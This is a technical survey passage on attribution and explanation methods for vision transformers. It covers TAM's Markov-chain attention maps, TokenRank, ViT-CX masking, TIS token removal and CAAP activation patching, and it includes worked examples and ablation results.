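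The setting $l_{\text{end}}$ can stop the chain early. On ViT-B/16, a value of 0 uses all eleven layers below the last, so the walker makes 5.5 further moves on average. A value of 4 uses only layers 11 down to 5, which reduces the average to 3.5.

The state is the same for every class. To make the map class-specific, TAM computes a weight for each token from the gradients of the class output $F_c$ with respect to the last layer's attention weights. It averages them over $m = 20$ steps from a black image to the real image $X$, and sets negative values to zero:

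$$w^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F_c\!\left(\frac{k}{m}X\right)}{\partial A^{(B)}}\right), \qquad \text{map} = w^c \odot s$$

The formula produces a matrix of gradients for each head. The TAM code, which Yuan and colleagues released in the open-source library InterpretDL, removes negative values in each head, averages over the heads and keeps the class token's row.

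In the three-token model, the state starts at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Passing it through the earlier layer gives (0.19, 0.52, 0.29), and averaging this with the old state gives (0.195, 0.51, 0.295). The value for patch p1 is now well above the value for p2. If the gradient weights for some class are 0.1 for p1 and 0.4 for p2, the final scores are 0.051 and 0.118, so p2 ranks first. The weights for another class might rank p1 first, but they would multiply the same state values, 0.51 and 0.295.

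One photograph in the paper shows why the class matters. Its label is "sorrel", a type of horse, but ViT-B/16 gave "worm fence" a probability of 93.7% and "sorrel" only 5.5%. The TAM and Transformer Attribution maps for the prediction both highlight the fence, while Rollout highlights fine details that have little to do with the decision.

TAM averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, but it loses completeness, so its scores don't add up to the class score or to any change in it. This is because the path runs through images while the gradients are taken with respect to attention weights, and TAM multiplies those gradients by the state rather than by the change in the weights.

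The final multiplication also combines numbers from different depths. The gradient weight for p1 describes the token in p1's position as it enters the last layer, when it already contains information from other patches, while the state after the chain describes p1 at the bottom of the network. Applying the weights first and then sending the result down through the layers, as Transformer Attribution does, would be more consistent. In the example, if the class token's own weight is zero, this order gives p1 0.057 and p2 0.099. p2 still ranks first, but the ratio of its score to p1's falls from 2.3 to 1.7. Yuan and colleagues put the gradients at the end to suppress noise that the transitions introduce. Residual connections help tokens keep their own information, so the mismatch may do little harm, but they don't test the other order in the paper.

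### How the chain differs from rollout

Rollout gave the row (0.4475, 0.33, 0.2225) for the same three tokens. The difference comes entirely from the last layer. Rollout mixes the identity matrix into every layer, including the last, while TAM starts from the last layer's attention weights as they are. The two rows have a simple relation:

$$\text{rollout} = \tfrac12\,(\text{class row of rollout through the earlier layers}) + \tfrac12\, s$$

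In the example, the class row for the earlier layer is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Averaging it with (0.195, 0.51, 0.295) gives exactly rollout's class row, (0.4475, 0.33, 0.2225).

The omission reduces the weight on the class token's uninformative starting vector from 0.4475 in rollout to 0.195. However, the last residual connection also carries what the class token collected from the patches in earlier layers. TAM counts this only in proportion to the class token's attention to itself in the last layer, here 0.2. If most of the evidence reached the class token before the last layer, TAM would underestimate the contribution of the patches that supplied it.

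The InterpretDL documentation mentions another difference, that TAM multiplies from the last layer to the first and rollout from the first to the last. This doesn't change the result, because a product of matrices is the same however the factors are grouped, but it does save some arithmetic. Carrying one row through a layer of ViT-B/16 takes about 39,000 multiplications, whereas multiplying two full matrices takes about 7.6 million. Rollout's class row could be computed the same way.

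### What the Markov reading adds

Treating attention as a Markov chain adds very little to TAM beyond the matrix product. Yuan and colleagues argue that a ViT resembles a Markov process because the tokens leaving a layer depend only on the tokens entering it. This is true of almost any layered network, and it does not imply that attention weights are the right transition probabilities. Each row of attention weights sums to one, as transition probabilities must, but this holds even in an untrained model.

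Nothing in the network moves at random. Like rollout, the chain ignores value vectors and MLPs, so the random walk follows the attention weights, which may not reflect how information flowed through the network.

The most useful theorems about Markov chains also don't apply to TAM. They mostly describe processes that use the same transition matrix at every step, which usually settle into a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on where they started. TAM uses a different matrix at each layer. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) describe such a product as a time-dependent chain in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*. Its state has no fixed distribution to settle into, and eleven steps at most would leave little time to settle.

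One idea from the theory does carry over, which is that each step is an averaging and so tends to reduce differences between starting points. In the three-token model, a walker on the class token and a walker on p1 start with the distributions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which don't overlap. After one step through the earlier layer, the distributions are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which overlap by a quarter. The more layers a chain crosses, the less its result may depend on what the class token attended to at the top, which could be one reason to stop early.

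### The ablations

Yuan and colleagues tested reduced versions of TAM on ViT-B/16. The scores are percentages. Lower is better for deletion and positive perturbation, and higher is better for the rest.

| Version | Deletion | Insertion | Positive | Negative | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain, no early stop | 13.07 | 61.92 | 20.30 | 59.94 | 76.21 | 58.54 | 85.29 |
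| Plain gradients in place of integrated ones | 13.96 | 60.63 | 21.36 | 57.97 | 71.32 | 53.08 | 83.06 |
| No transitions | 15.91 | 57.92 | 22.37 | 56.30 | 77.29 | 52.50 | 84.44 |
| Stop at layer 4 | 12.77 | 63.23 | 19.67 | 61.53 | 81.57 | 63.37 | 86.30 |
| Stop at layer 8 | 13.31 | 61.36 | 20.88 | 58.56 | 78.13 | 55.43 | 83.25 |
| Stop at layer 10 | 15.14 | 59.11 | 22.23 | 57.14 | 75.87 | 49.21 | 83.20 |
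| Stop at layer 11 | 16.24 | 57.74 | 22.58 | 56.59 | 77.29 | 52.50 | 84.44 |

Both the transitions and the integrated gradients improve TAM's results. Without the transitions, insertion falls by 4 points and mIoU by 6. The chain improves positive perturbation by 2.1 points and negative perturbation by 3.6, more than the one to two points Transformer Attribution gained by using all the layers instead of only the last. Replacing the integrated gradients with plain ones lowers insertion by 1.3 points and mIoU by 5.5. The table has no version with the chain but without gradients, so it does not show how much the class information contributes.

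Only pixel accuracy is higher without transitions, by about a point. Maps from the last layer alone may be sparser. A sparse map helps pixel accuracy by leaving most of the background unmarked, but it hurts mIoU by missing much of the object.

Stopping at layer 11 leaves no transitions, so it is the same setting as "no transitions". The two have identical segmentation scores, but their other four scores differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these tests vary between runs. By that standard, nearby stopping points perform similarly. Insertion, for example, is between 62.8 and 63.2 for every stop from layer 1 to layer 5.

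Even so, stopping somewhere in that range is clearly better than not stopping. Including layer 1, the one nearest the input, lowers mIoU from 61.40 to 58.54. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the layers near the input mostly handle common local features, which contribute little to recognising the object. Loss of detail through repeated averaging would produce a similar pattern, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing several stopping layers on a deeper model might help distinguish them, but for the 24-layer ViT-L/16 they report only a stop at layer 4, which leaves nineteen transitions.

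Early stopping also concentrates the map. In the energy-based pointing game, precision is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's box, and recall is the score inside the box divided by the number of pixels there. Stopping at layer 4 raises precision slightly, from 55.26 to 55.76, but lowers recall from 9.43 to 5.62.

The case for stopping at layer 4 is weakened by its reliance on the same scores that the paper uses to compare TAM with other methods. This probably inflates TAM's results only a little, since stopping at any layer from 1 to 7 improves insertion over the full chain. The difference in defaults between implementations matters more. InterpretDL stops at layer 4, but *TAM* in the txv library runs the full chain unless the user changes the setting. Two researchers could both report results for "TAM" while using versions that differ by nearly 5 points of mIoU.

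More recent work on speeding up ViTs gives another reason why long chains might go wrong. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also adds the identity matrix to each layer's attention and multiplies the layers together. As the product includes more layers, more of the probability collects on the attention sink, a token, usually in the background, that attracts a lot of attention but carries little information about the object. The rows for different tokens also become more alike. *ASAP* stops multiplying when the sink appears, then merges the patches whose rows resemble the sink's row.

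On DeiT-Base, a ViT of the same size as ViT-B/16, this raised throughput by 48% and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. Using a single layer's attention instead of the product lowered accuracy by 2.37 points. The chain therefore contains useful information that one layer lacks, at least for finding background patches. However, Lee and colleagues multiply from the first layer up, so their matrices are in the opposite order to TAM's. Their result makes it plausible that TAM's longer chains drift towards a sink, but does not show it.

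### Bidirectional Attention

TAM averages the heads of each layer equally. *Beyond Intuition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Three of its five researchers had also worked on TAM, and their method, Bidirectional Attention, keeps TAM's overall plan. It uses the chain rule to split the derivative of the output with respect to each token into two parts. "Attention perception" covers how tokens combine into the vector that the classifier uses, and "reasoning feedback" covers how the prediction depends on that vector. As in TAM, the feedback part uses integrated gradients on the last attention map.

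The perception part comes in two versions. In the code in InterpretDL, the head-wise version gives each head an importance $I_h$, computed from its attention matrix and the gradient of that matrix. The importances in a layer sum to one:

$$I_h \propto \operatorname{mean}\left|A_h^{\top}\,\nabla A_h\right|, \qquad \bar A = \sum_h I_h A_h, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs upwards through the layers. By default, the update skips the first three layers, which keeps a form of TAM's early stopping. It also includes the identity matrix in the last layer, restoring the residual connection that TAM omits.

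In the three-token model, the two heads of the last layer have class rows (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their unweighted average is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If the heads are weighted by importances of 0.25 and 0.75, the average becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and p1 loses its lead over p2 in that layer. Weighting by importance seems a sensible correction when a few heads contribute most of the model's output.

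It is still coarse, because every weight within a head gets the same multiplier. Because of the absolute value, a head that opposes the class can rank as high as one that supports it. The code in InterpretDL computes the head importances without using the requested class, so they are the same for every class. As in TAM, the requested class affects the map only through the last step.

The token-wise version averages the heads equally but multiplies each token's attention weights by the length of its vector after the value and output projections, divided by the length before them. A patch whose vector shrinks in those projections therefore counts for less. Kobayashi and colleagues found that large attention weights in BERT often went to small vectors, and this scaling corrects the chain for that problem more directly than anything in TAM.

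Chen and colleagues report clear improvements in faithfulness over earlier methods on BERT, ViT and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also test a ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. TAM as published could not handle that model because TAM's chain starts from the class token's row.

### Attention Chains and TokenRank

Erel and colleagues treat attention more literally as a Markov chain. They apply a single attention matrix repeatedly, so that a walker keeps moving within the same layer, and they call each move a bounce. Since the matrix doesn't change, the walker's distribution approaches a stationary vector, which they call TokenRank after PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. They can guarantee that there is only one such vector by occasionally sending the walker to a random token, as PageRank does with web pages.

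In the earlier layer of the three-token model, for example, one bounce from the class token gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so p1 and p2 are equal. A second bounce gives (0.25, 0.42, 0.33). Patch p1 now has the larger value because it attends mostly to itself, so a walker that reaches it tends to stay there. Further bounces approach (0.18, 0.55, 0.27) from any starting point.

Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix makes the chain converge more slowly, but Erel and colleagues show that it leaves the stationary vector unchanged. It does change the results of rollout and TAM, where each layer has its own matrix.

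How quickly the chain settles depends on the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue, and a larger value means slower settling. In one head of DINOv1, a ViT trained without labels, the value was 0.44 for a real photograph and 0.16 for an image of random pixels. Erel and colleagues explain that tokens from similar regions attend to one another, which keeps the walker among them for a while, whereas in noise the walker scatters. They also use the eigenvalue to weight the heads, which requires no class or gradient. In a segmentation test, this weighting raised mIoU only slightly, from 70.02 to 70.20.

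The bounces themselves had a larger effect in that test, which used the same ImageNet images as Chefer and colleagues' segmentation test. The model was FLUX, an image generator, and the chain started from the word that named the object. One bounce gave an mIoU of 64.02 and two gave 70.20, but three gave only 63.32. The proposed explanation is that later bounces emphasise hub tokens, which are usually in the background. TAM also did worse when its chain was too long, although its steps cross different layers.

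An experiment with classifiers comes closer to testing faithfulness. Erel and colleagues ranked the patches in each head, then blocked attention to the highest-ranked ones in the first half of the layers and measured how fast accuracy fell on 5,000 ImageNet images. A lower area under the normalised accuracy curve is better. For ordinary supervised ViTs, it was 0.26 with TokenRank, 0.33 with the class token's attention and 0.79 with a random order. Adding up the attention that each patch receives gave 0.27, so on these models TokenRank's stationary vector was hardly better than one step of the chain from a uniform start. It had a clearer lead on DINOv2, a later model trained without labels, at 0.64 against 0.71.

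A basic objection to using TokenRank as an explanation is that the network applies each attention matrix only once, so a second bounce in the same layer follows a path that the model never computed. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention itself implements only direct influence between tokens, and they distinguish their work from methods that explain an output by its input. TokenRank is better understood as a summary of one attention matrix.

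*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses PageRank on an attention chain to rank the tokens that a language model keeps in memory. In one version, the random walk regularly restarts from a chosen set of tokens, so the result always depends on that starting set. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) computes TokenRank for an image generator. It adds a second score, which multiplies the attention a token receives by the squared length of its value vector, on the grounds that attention weights alone do not fully reflect the information a token carries.

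## ViT-CX: masking the image with patterns taken from patch embeddings

ViT-CX hides parts of the image, runs the classifier on what is left and records the probability of the chosen class. It uses the model's internal vectors only to choose which parts to hide, and it does not propagate relevance or chain attention weights. Xie and colleagues presented the method at the AI conference IJCAI in 2023.

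*ViT-CX: Causal Explanation of Vision Transformers* objects that attention weights leave out the contents of the patches' vectors, called patch embeddings, and conjectures that these embeddings would make better explanations. Avoiding attention weights also has a practical benefit. Rollout, Transformer Attribution and TAM all take their maps from the class token's row, but some transformers, such as Swin, have no class token. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring tokens as it goes. ViT-CX needs only a grid of patch embeddings and a class probability, so it also works on Swin.

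Masking is an older idea than vision transformers. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, uses thousands of random masks. Score-CAM, a 2020 method for convolutional networks, uses the network's own feature maps as masks. If $M_i(x)$ is 0 where mask $i$ hides pixel $x$ and 1 where it leaves the pixel fully visible, and $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the basic formula is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_c(X \odot M_i)\, M_i(x)$$

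Each pixel's saliency is the sum of the scores of the masks that show it. Xie and colleagues tried Score-CAM on ViTs using ViT feature maps, and some of the resulting saliency maps made no sense. ViT-CX consists mostly of corrections to this formula.

### From 768 feature maps to about 63 masks

On ViT-B/16, the method arranges the last layer's 196 patch tokens, each 768 numbers long, on the 14 × 14 grid. The first number of every token makes one small image, the second makes another, and so on, which gives 768 feature maps. ViT-CX enlarges each map $F_j$ to the size of the input and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

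$$M_j = \frac{F_j - \min F_j}{\max F_j - \min F_j}$$

The rescaling keeps the pattern of a feature map but discards its sign and strength. A map with values of −3 on a fish and −1 on the water becomes a mask that hides the fish. A map that varies only between 0.01 and 0.02 gets the same full contrast as one that varies between −5 and 5.

Running the model on 768 masked images is slow, so ViT-CX merges masks that look alike. It measures likeness by cosine similarity, the product of two masks divided by their lengths:

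$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{M_i \cdot M_j}{\lVert M_i\rVert\,\lVert M_j\rVert}$$

For ViT-B/16, the mean similarity between pairs of masks is 0.92, averaged over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The clustering starts with every mask in its own group, repeatedly merges the closest two groups, and stops when the closest two are more than 0.1 apart, where distance is one minus similarity. The mean of each group becomes a new mask, which leaves an average of 63 masks per image.

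A similarity of 0.92 is less high than it sounds, because the masks have no negative values and even unrelated ones score high on this measure. Two masks with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 have an expected similarity of about 0.75. If the values instead have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected similarity is about 0.92. Xie and colleagues found that masks from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, are much less alike, and they concluded that clustering would lose too much information there. Part of this difference may come from ResNet's ReLUs, which set many values to zero. The better argument for clustering is that it hardly changes ViT-CX's test scores, as the ablation below shows.

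For Swin-B, the masks come from the last block of the second-to-last stage, because the final stage has a coarser grid. With a stricter distance limit of 0.05, about 95 masks remain.

### The goldfish silhouette

ViT-B/16 gave one photograph of a goldfish a "goldfish" probability of 0.998. When a mask blacked out the fish and left the background visible, the probability was still 0.973. The mask removed the fish's colour and texture, but the blacked-out area still had the shape of a goldfish. The basic formula would credit nearly all of the 0.973 to the background. Xie and colleagues connect the high probability to earlier findings that ViTs are good at recognising shapes.

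The score of 0.973 accurately reflects how the model responds to a goldfish-shaped hole, but it is a mistake to attribute that score to the pixels around the hole.

ViT-CX deals with this by adding random noise to the hidden pixels. It draws Gaussian noise $Z$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and scales it by how much the mask hides, so that visible pixels stay nearly clean. Because noise alone can lower the probability, the method also measures how much the same noise lowers it on the unmasked image, and adds that amount back:

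$$s_i = f_c(X \odot M_i + \epsilon_i) + \big[f_c(X) - f_c(X + \epsilon_i)\big], \qquad \epsilon_i = (1 - M_i)\,Z$$

The paper gives the numbers for two masks of the goldfish image:

| Mask | Masked image | Masked image with noise | Whole image with noise | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the fish | 0.973 | 0.005 | 0.991 | 0.012 |
| Shows the fish | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.993 |

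For the first mask, the corrected score is 0.005 + 0.998 − 0.991 = 0.012. The noise removes the false credit and barely affects the mask that shows the fish.

The term in brackets is accurate only if noise lowers the probability for the masked image as much as it does for the whole image. This hardly matters in the goldfish example, where the correction is at most 0.012. But suppose the noise lowered the probability for a whole image from 0.9 to 0.5. A mask that hid all the evidence would then score about 0.4 instead of 0, and a good mask could score more than 1. Masks that hide more also add more noise, so they would tend to get the largest corrections. The correction is therefore most reliable for images that the model classifies confidently with or without noise.

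### Overdetermination and pixel coverage

Many photographs contain more evidence than a classifier needs. For example, either a dog's head or its body may be enough for the right answer. Xie and colleagues call this causal overdetermination. With ViT-B/16, they found a mean mask score above 0.9 for 20.95% of the ImageNet validation images.

Some of this may be due to the masks rather than the images. A mask value of 0.5 only dims a pixel to half its strength, so a soft mask can leave the whole object recognisable. However, Xie and colleagues cite independent evidence that supports real redundancy: in earlier work, ViTs were more robust than many convolutional networks to the removal of small patches.

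When almost every mask scores close to 1, adding up the scores amounts to counting masks. Let $\rho(x)$ be the coverage of a pixel, $\mu$ the mean score of the $K$ masks, and $\beta_i = s_i - \mu$ the amount by which mask $i$ differs from the mean:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} M_i(x), \qquad S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i M_i(x) + \mu K \rho(x)$$

Only the first term depends on which masks scored well. If the scores are all high and nearly equal, the second term outweighs it, and the map shows how often each pixel was visible. This happened with a photograph of a dog sled, where the uncorrected map looked almost the same as the coverage map.

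The remedy is to divide by the coverage:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{S(x)}{\rho(x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i \frac{M_i(x)}{\rho(x)} + \mu K$$

The second term is now the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map for display removes it. Pixels with no coverage get a score of zero.

If three binary masks each score 0.95, and pixel $a$ is visible in all three but pixel $b$ in only one, the raw sums are 2.85 for $a$ and 0.95 for $b$, although the scores are no evidence that $a$ matters more. Dividing each sum by the pixel's coverage, which is 1 for $a$ and ⅓ for $b$, gives a corrected value of 2.85 for both. If one of the two masks that show $a$ but not $b$ scores only 0.50 instead, the corrected values are 2.40 for $a$ and 2.85 for $b$, so $b$ ranks first. The raw sums, 2.40 and 0.95, would still rank $a$ first.

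Apart from the constant factor $K$, the corrected value is the average score of the masks that show the pixel, weighted by how visible the pixel is in each. Petsiuk and colleagues had already used this correction to even out the coverage of random masks. Xie and colleagues add an explanation of why it matters so much for ViTs.

The correction cannot add evidence when the masks provide little. In the overdetermined images, the variance of the scores averaged 0.036. If two or three of 63 masks scored near zero and the rest scored close to 1, the variance would be about that large. The map of such an image could then depend mostly on the few masks that happened to bring the score near zero. Rescaling hides this because it stretches small differences over the full range of the heatmap.

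### What the ablation shows

Xie and colleagues tested reduced versions of ViT-CX on a version of DeiT-Base (DeiT-B) that has an extra token for learning from another network. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion and the pointing game.

| Version | Masks | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70 | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.93% | 1.15 |
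| No clustering | 768 | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.52% | 8.23 |
| Random masks | 5,000 | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.12% | 77.78 |
| No noise correction | 70 | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.78% | 0.98 |
| No coverage correction | 70 | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.37% | 1.12 |
| Neither correction | 70 | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.56% | 0.95 |

The coverage correction matters slightly more than the noise correction on all three tests. Leaving out both is worse than leaving out just one, so the two do not simply fix the same problem. Clustering makes the method seven times faster, with a small loss on insertion and small gains on the other two tests.

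The version with random masks keeps both corrections, so its lower scores come from the masks themselves. Patterns from patch embeddings are clearly better than random ones, even when there are 70 times as many random ones. This is good evidence for using masks that follow the contents of the image, but weaker evidence for the conjecture about embeddings and attention, because the ablation has no version with masks made from attention weights. ViT-CX outperformed every complete attention-based method that Xie and colleagues compared it with, but those methods also lack the masking step.

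### In what sense the explanation is causal

The method's full name is ViT-CausalX, and "causal" is partly justified because the method experiments on the model. It changes the input, keeps the model fixed and observes the output, whereas an attention map only records what happened in one run. Each mask score measures how the class probability changes when a particular set of pixels becomes darker and noisier.

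ViT-CX scores individual pixels less directly because it never tests a pixel on its own. Suppose one mask shows a fish and the plants beside it and scores 0.95, while another shows only open water and scores 0.05. The plants get the same value as the fish, whether or not the model used them. More masks that separate the two would help, but ViT-CX makes its masks from the embeddings. If the embeddings group the plants with the fish, the map will too.

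The method also never changes the patch embeddings, so it can't show that the model uses what they contain. According to the paper, the masks come from the output of the last attention module. In a ViT with a class token, the patch tokens can't affect the prediction after that point, because no attention step remains to pass their contents to the class token. Overwriting those 196 vectors would change the masks completely but leave the class probability the same. The example that Xie and colleagues published with their code instead uses the normalised vectors that enter the last attention module. These can still affect the class token, so they are a more sensible choice.

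Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the information readable from a token need not match the token's influence on the prediction. They trained a 12-layer ViT to count black shapes on a grid, then replaced tokens from one image with tokens from another to see whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear classifiers to read the count from the tokens. In the final layers, the classifiers could read the count from an object's token with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing the token no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing it could change the prediction, although the classifiers read the count poorly.

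This does not invalidate ViT-CX, because the method uses embeddings only to choose which pixels to hide, and a separate test on the masked images measures the effect of hiding them. Poor embeddings would produce uninformative masks and a vague or overly coarse map. But the causal evidence concerns the pixels, so the claim about what embeddings contain remains a conjecture, even though it leads to good masks.

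### Whether a late token still describes its own patch

The masks make sense only if each token still represents the part of the image at its grid position. By the last layer, eleven earlier layers could have mixed information from other tokens into each one, and residual connections don't guarantee that a token keeps its own content.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested a related assumption on dozens of trained models. They applied the classifier to each patch token instead of the class token, usually in the next-to-last layer, and checked whether tokens on the object had a higher average score for the correct class than tokens on the background. The object tokens scored higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16 and 92.2% for DeiT-B/16, but in only 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S/16 and 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimiser, sharpness-aware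 minimisation. The last two models classify images well, even though their background tokens usually score higher for the object's class than the object's own tokens do.

They also note that in most ViT classifiers the training loss does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens. This is another reason to prefer the version in the ViT-CX code, which takes its embeddings from just before the last attention step.

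ViT-CX is less vulnerable to such reversals than a method that classifies each token. If a feature map is low on the object and high on the background, the mask hides the object, gets a low score and lowers the background's value. The embeddings need to separate the object from its surroundings, but either side can have the higher numbers. Testing ViT-CX on DeiT-S would still be useful, because Xie and colleagues used the base versions of ViT and DeiT, where tokens mostly match their patches.

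Huang and Chang found a more direct sign of mixing. They took an object's token from the middle layers of a run with two objects and put it into a run where the same object was alone. The predicted count rose from 1 to 2, although the image still contained one object. This shows that a token can carry information about parts of the image outside its own location. The effect may be weaker in photographs, because the shapes in the experiment were artificial and fit the patches exactly.

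### Removing tokens instead of pixels

ViT-CX needs its noise correction because it has to replace the hidden pixels with something. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, presented at a computer vision workshop in 2023, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues point out that the replacement can accidentally resemble another class, which lowers the probability of the class under study. Their method, TIS, avoids this by leaving the hidden parts of the image out of the input sequence, which is possible because a transformer accepts sequences of any length.

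TIS first runs the whole image and collects the patch embeddings from every layer, not just the last. On ViT-B/16 this gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 feature maps, which k-means clustering reduces to 1,024. In each of these, TIS marks the 98 highest of the 196 patches with 1 and the rest with 0. It then runs the model once per mask. The image passes through the patch projection and receives its position embeddings as usual, but only the marked tokens enter the first layer. If $w_{j,c}$ is the resulting probability of class $c$ for mask $M_j$, the map is

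$$\mathrm{TIS}_c = \frac{\sum_j w_{j,c}\, M_j}{\sum_j M_j}$$

The division is the same coverage correction as in ViT-CX. No noise is needed, because the missing patches have no colour. This would not remove the goldfish problem entirely, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. In principle, the model could still detect a fish-shaped gap, though without a black area to make the outline obvious. A sequence with half its tokens missing is also unlike the complete images that a standard classifier trains on.

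Englebert and colleagues compared TIS with ViT-CX on 5,000 images. On DeiT-Base, with the mean colour as the fill, insertion minus deletion was 0.42 for TIS and 0.31 for ViT-CX. TIS also scored higher with the three other fills. In the pointing game, TIS scored 82.5% and ViT-CX 70.0%. The methods differ in the number of masks, the layers the masks come from and whether the masks are binary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping tokens.

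TIS runs the model far more often than ViT-CX, though each run takes less compute because it uses half the tokens, and Englebert and colleagues got good results with as few as 128 masks. A larger restriction is that TIS doesn't work directly on Swin, whose windows need the complete grid that ViT-CX preserves.

An example from Englebert and colleagues shows a problem that TIS shares with ViT-CX. ImageNet labels a photograph of a bird "kite", but the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The TIS map for "bald eagle" highlights the bird, while the map for "kite" highlights the background. Removing the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle", and because the probabilities sum to one, this leaves more for the other classes, including "kite". Englebert and colleagues take the example as proof that TIS is strongly class-specific, but it also means that a high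 value can come from weakening another class rather than from evidence for the class itself. When they used the scores before the softmax, the "kite" map highlighted the bird too, but the maps became less class-specific. ViT-CX also uses probabilities, so its maps for unlikely classes need the same caution.

### Intervening on the activations

A method can only test what a patch's internal vectors do by changing them. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) does this with activation patching, a technique from research on the inner workings of language models. This means copying some of a network's internal values from one run into another and observing how the output changes. Huang and Chang's counting experiments also used this technique.

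The method, CAAP, runs the model on the photograph $x$ and on a plain white image $x_0$, and stores the activations $h^l$ of every layer $l$. For each patch $p$ it then builds a mixed run. The token for $p$ and its immediate neighbours, a 3 × 3 block called $S(p)$, come from the photograph, and all the other patch tokens come from the white image:

$$h^l_{S(p)} = h^l_{S(p)}(x), \qquad h^l_{\neg S(p)} = h^l_{\neg S(p)}(x_0), \qquad l = 1, \dots, \lceil \tfrac{2}{3}L \rceil$$

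A class token passes through all the layers and attends to this mixture, and its final probability for the class is the score of $p$. On a 12-layer ViT, the copying stops after layer 8, and the copied tokens then pass through the remaining layers as usual.

The copied tokens have already exchanged information with the rest of the photograph. Pasting a 3 × 3 block of pixels onto a white canvas would look similar, but those patches would pass through the network without their surroundings. Izadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 images with four large models. The scores are percentages.

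| Model | Deletion, pixels | Deletion, activations | Insertion, pixels | Insertion, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 55.63 | 42.67 | 69.51 | 73.42 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 43.86 | 34.35 | 75.33 | 75.88 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 49.79 | 43.11 | 79.41 | 80.09 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.33 | 31.56 | 64.50 | 64.84 |

Copying activations is better in every row, but almost all of the gain is in deletion, except on ViT-L/16. The paper also lists insertion minus deletion, but for the pixel version those figures don't match the separate insertion and deletion scores. On CLIP the listed difference is 14.93, whereas 75.33 − 43.86 is 31.47. If the separate scores are right, the advantage over pixels on CLIP is about 10 points, not the 27 implied by the listed differences.

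CAAP beat ViT-CX on insertion minus deletion by 8 points on ViT-L/16 and by less than 4 on ViT-B/16. ViT-CX scored higher in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, 67.19 to 65.63, but the gap is well within the margin of error.

CAAP scores all the patches in a single extra pass by giving each patch its own class token and restricting what that token can attend to. Methods that mask pixels need a separate pass for each masked image, because each mask changes all the later activations.

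The two-thirds limit is a compromise between stopping too early, which would copy tokens with little evidence about the class, and stopping too late, which would copy tokens that describe the whole scene. Izadi and colleagues measured attention between patches and found that patches of the same object attend to each other increasingly up to the middle layers, after which attention from the object to the background grows. Test scores were best at intermediate depths and changed little over a broad range, so the exact limit is not critical.

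Mixing starts before the limit, however. In Huang and Chang's 12-layer model, tokens carried information about other objects around layers 7 to 10, which overlap with the layers that CAAP copies. A background patch that has absorbed evidence from a nearby animal could therefore score well. The score would be correct for the token, but a reader of the heatmap would conclude that the background pixels support the class. ViT-CX and TIS avoid this problem because they remove patches before any mixing.

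CAAP also tests whether a patch's activations are enough to produce the class in an otherwise white image, not whether the model needed them in the photograph. This suits images where several regions are each sufficient and none is necessary. However, Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that mixing the photograph with a white image gives the network unusual activations. They saw no harm to performance from this, but the objection is the same kind that Englebert and colleagues make to masked pixels, applied to internal activations.

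*Where To Look?* (2026) uses a less artificial context. Its test applies to models that score how well an image matches a text. It adds noise to the image, restores the clean activation of one token in one layer, and measures how much of the lost score returns:

$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{r_{l,t} - n}{c - n}$$

Here $c$ is the score of the clean image, $n$ the score with noise, and $r_{l,t}$ the score after restoring token $t$ in layer $l$.

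If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.10 with noise and recovers to 0.25 after restoration, $\Gamma_{l,t}$ is 0.75. In this test the other tokens come from a damaged version of the same photograph, so they may still contain some of the evidence in the original.

The choice of context matters because patches can work together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that when activation patching estimates the effect of one component, the estimate also includes that component's interactions with others. Suppose only two patches in a photograph, p1 and p2, affect the probability of a class, which is 0.1 with neither patch, 0.3 with either one alone, and 0.9 with both. Copying p1 into a white image would raise the probability by 0.2, while removing it from the complete photograph would lower the probability by 0.6.

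## MUTEX: attention layers as a network that supplies the masks

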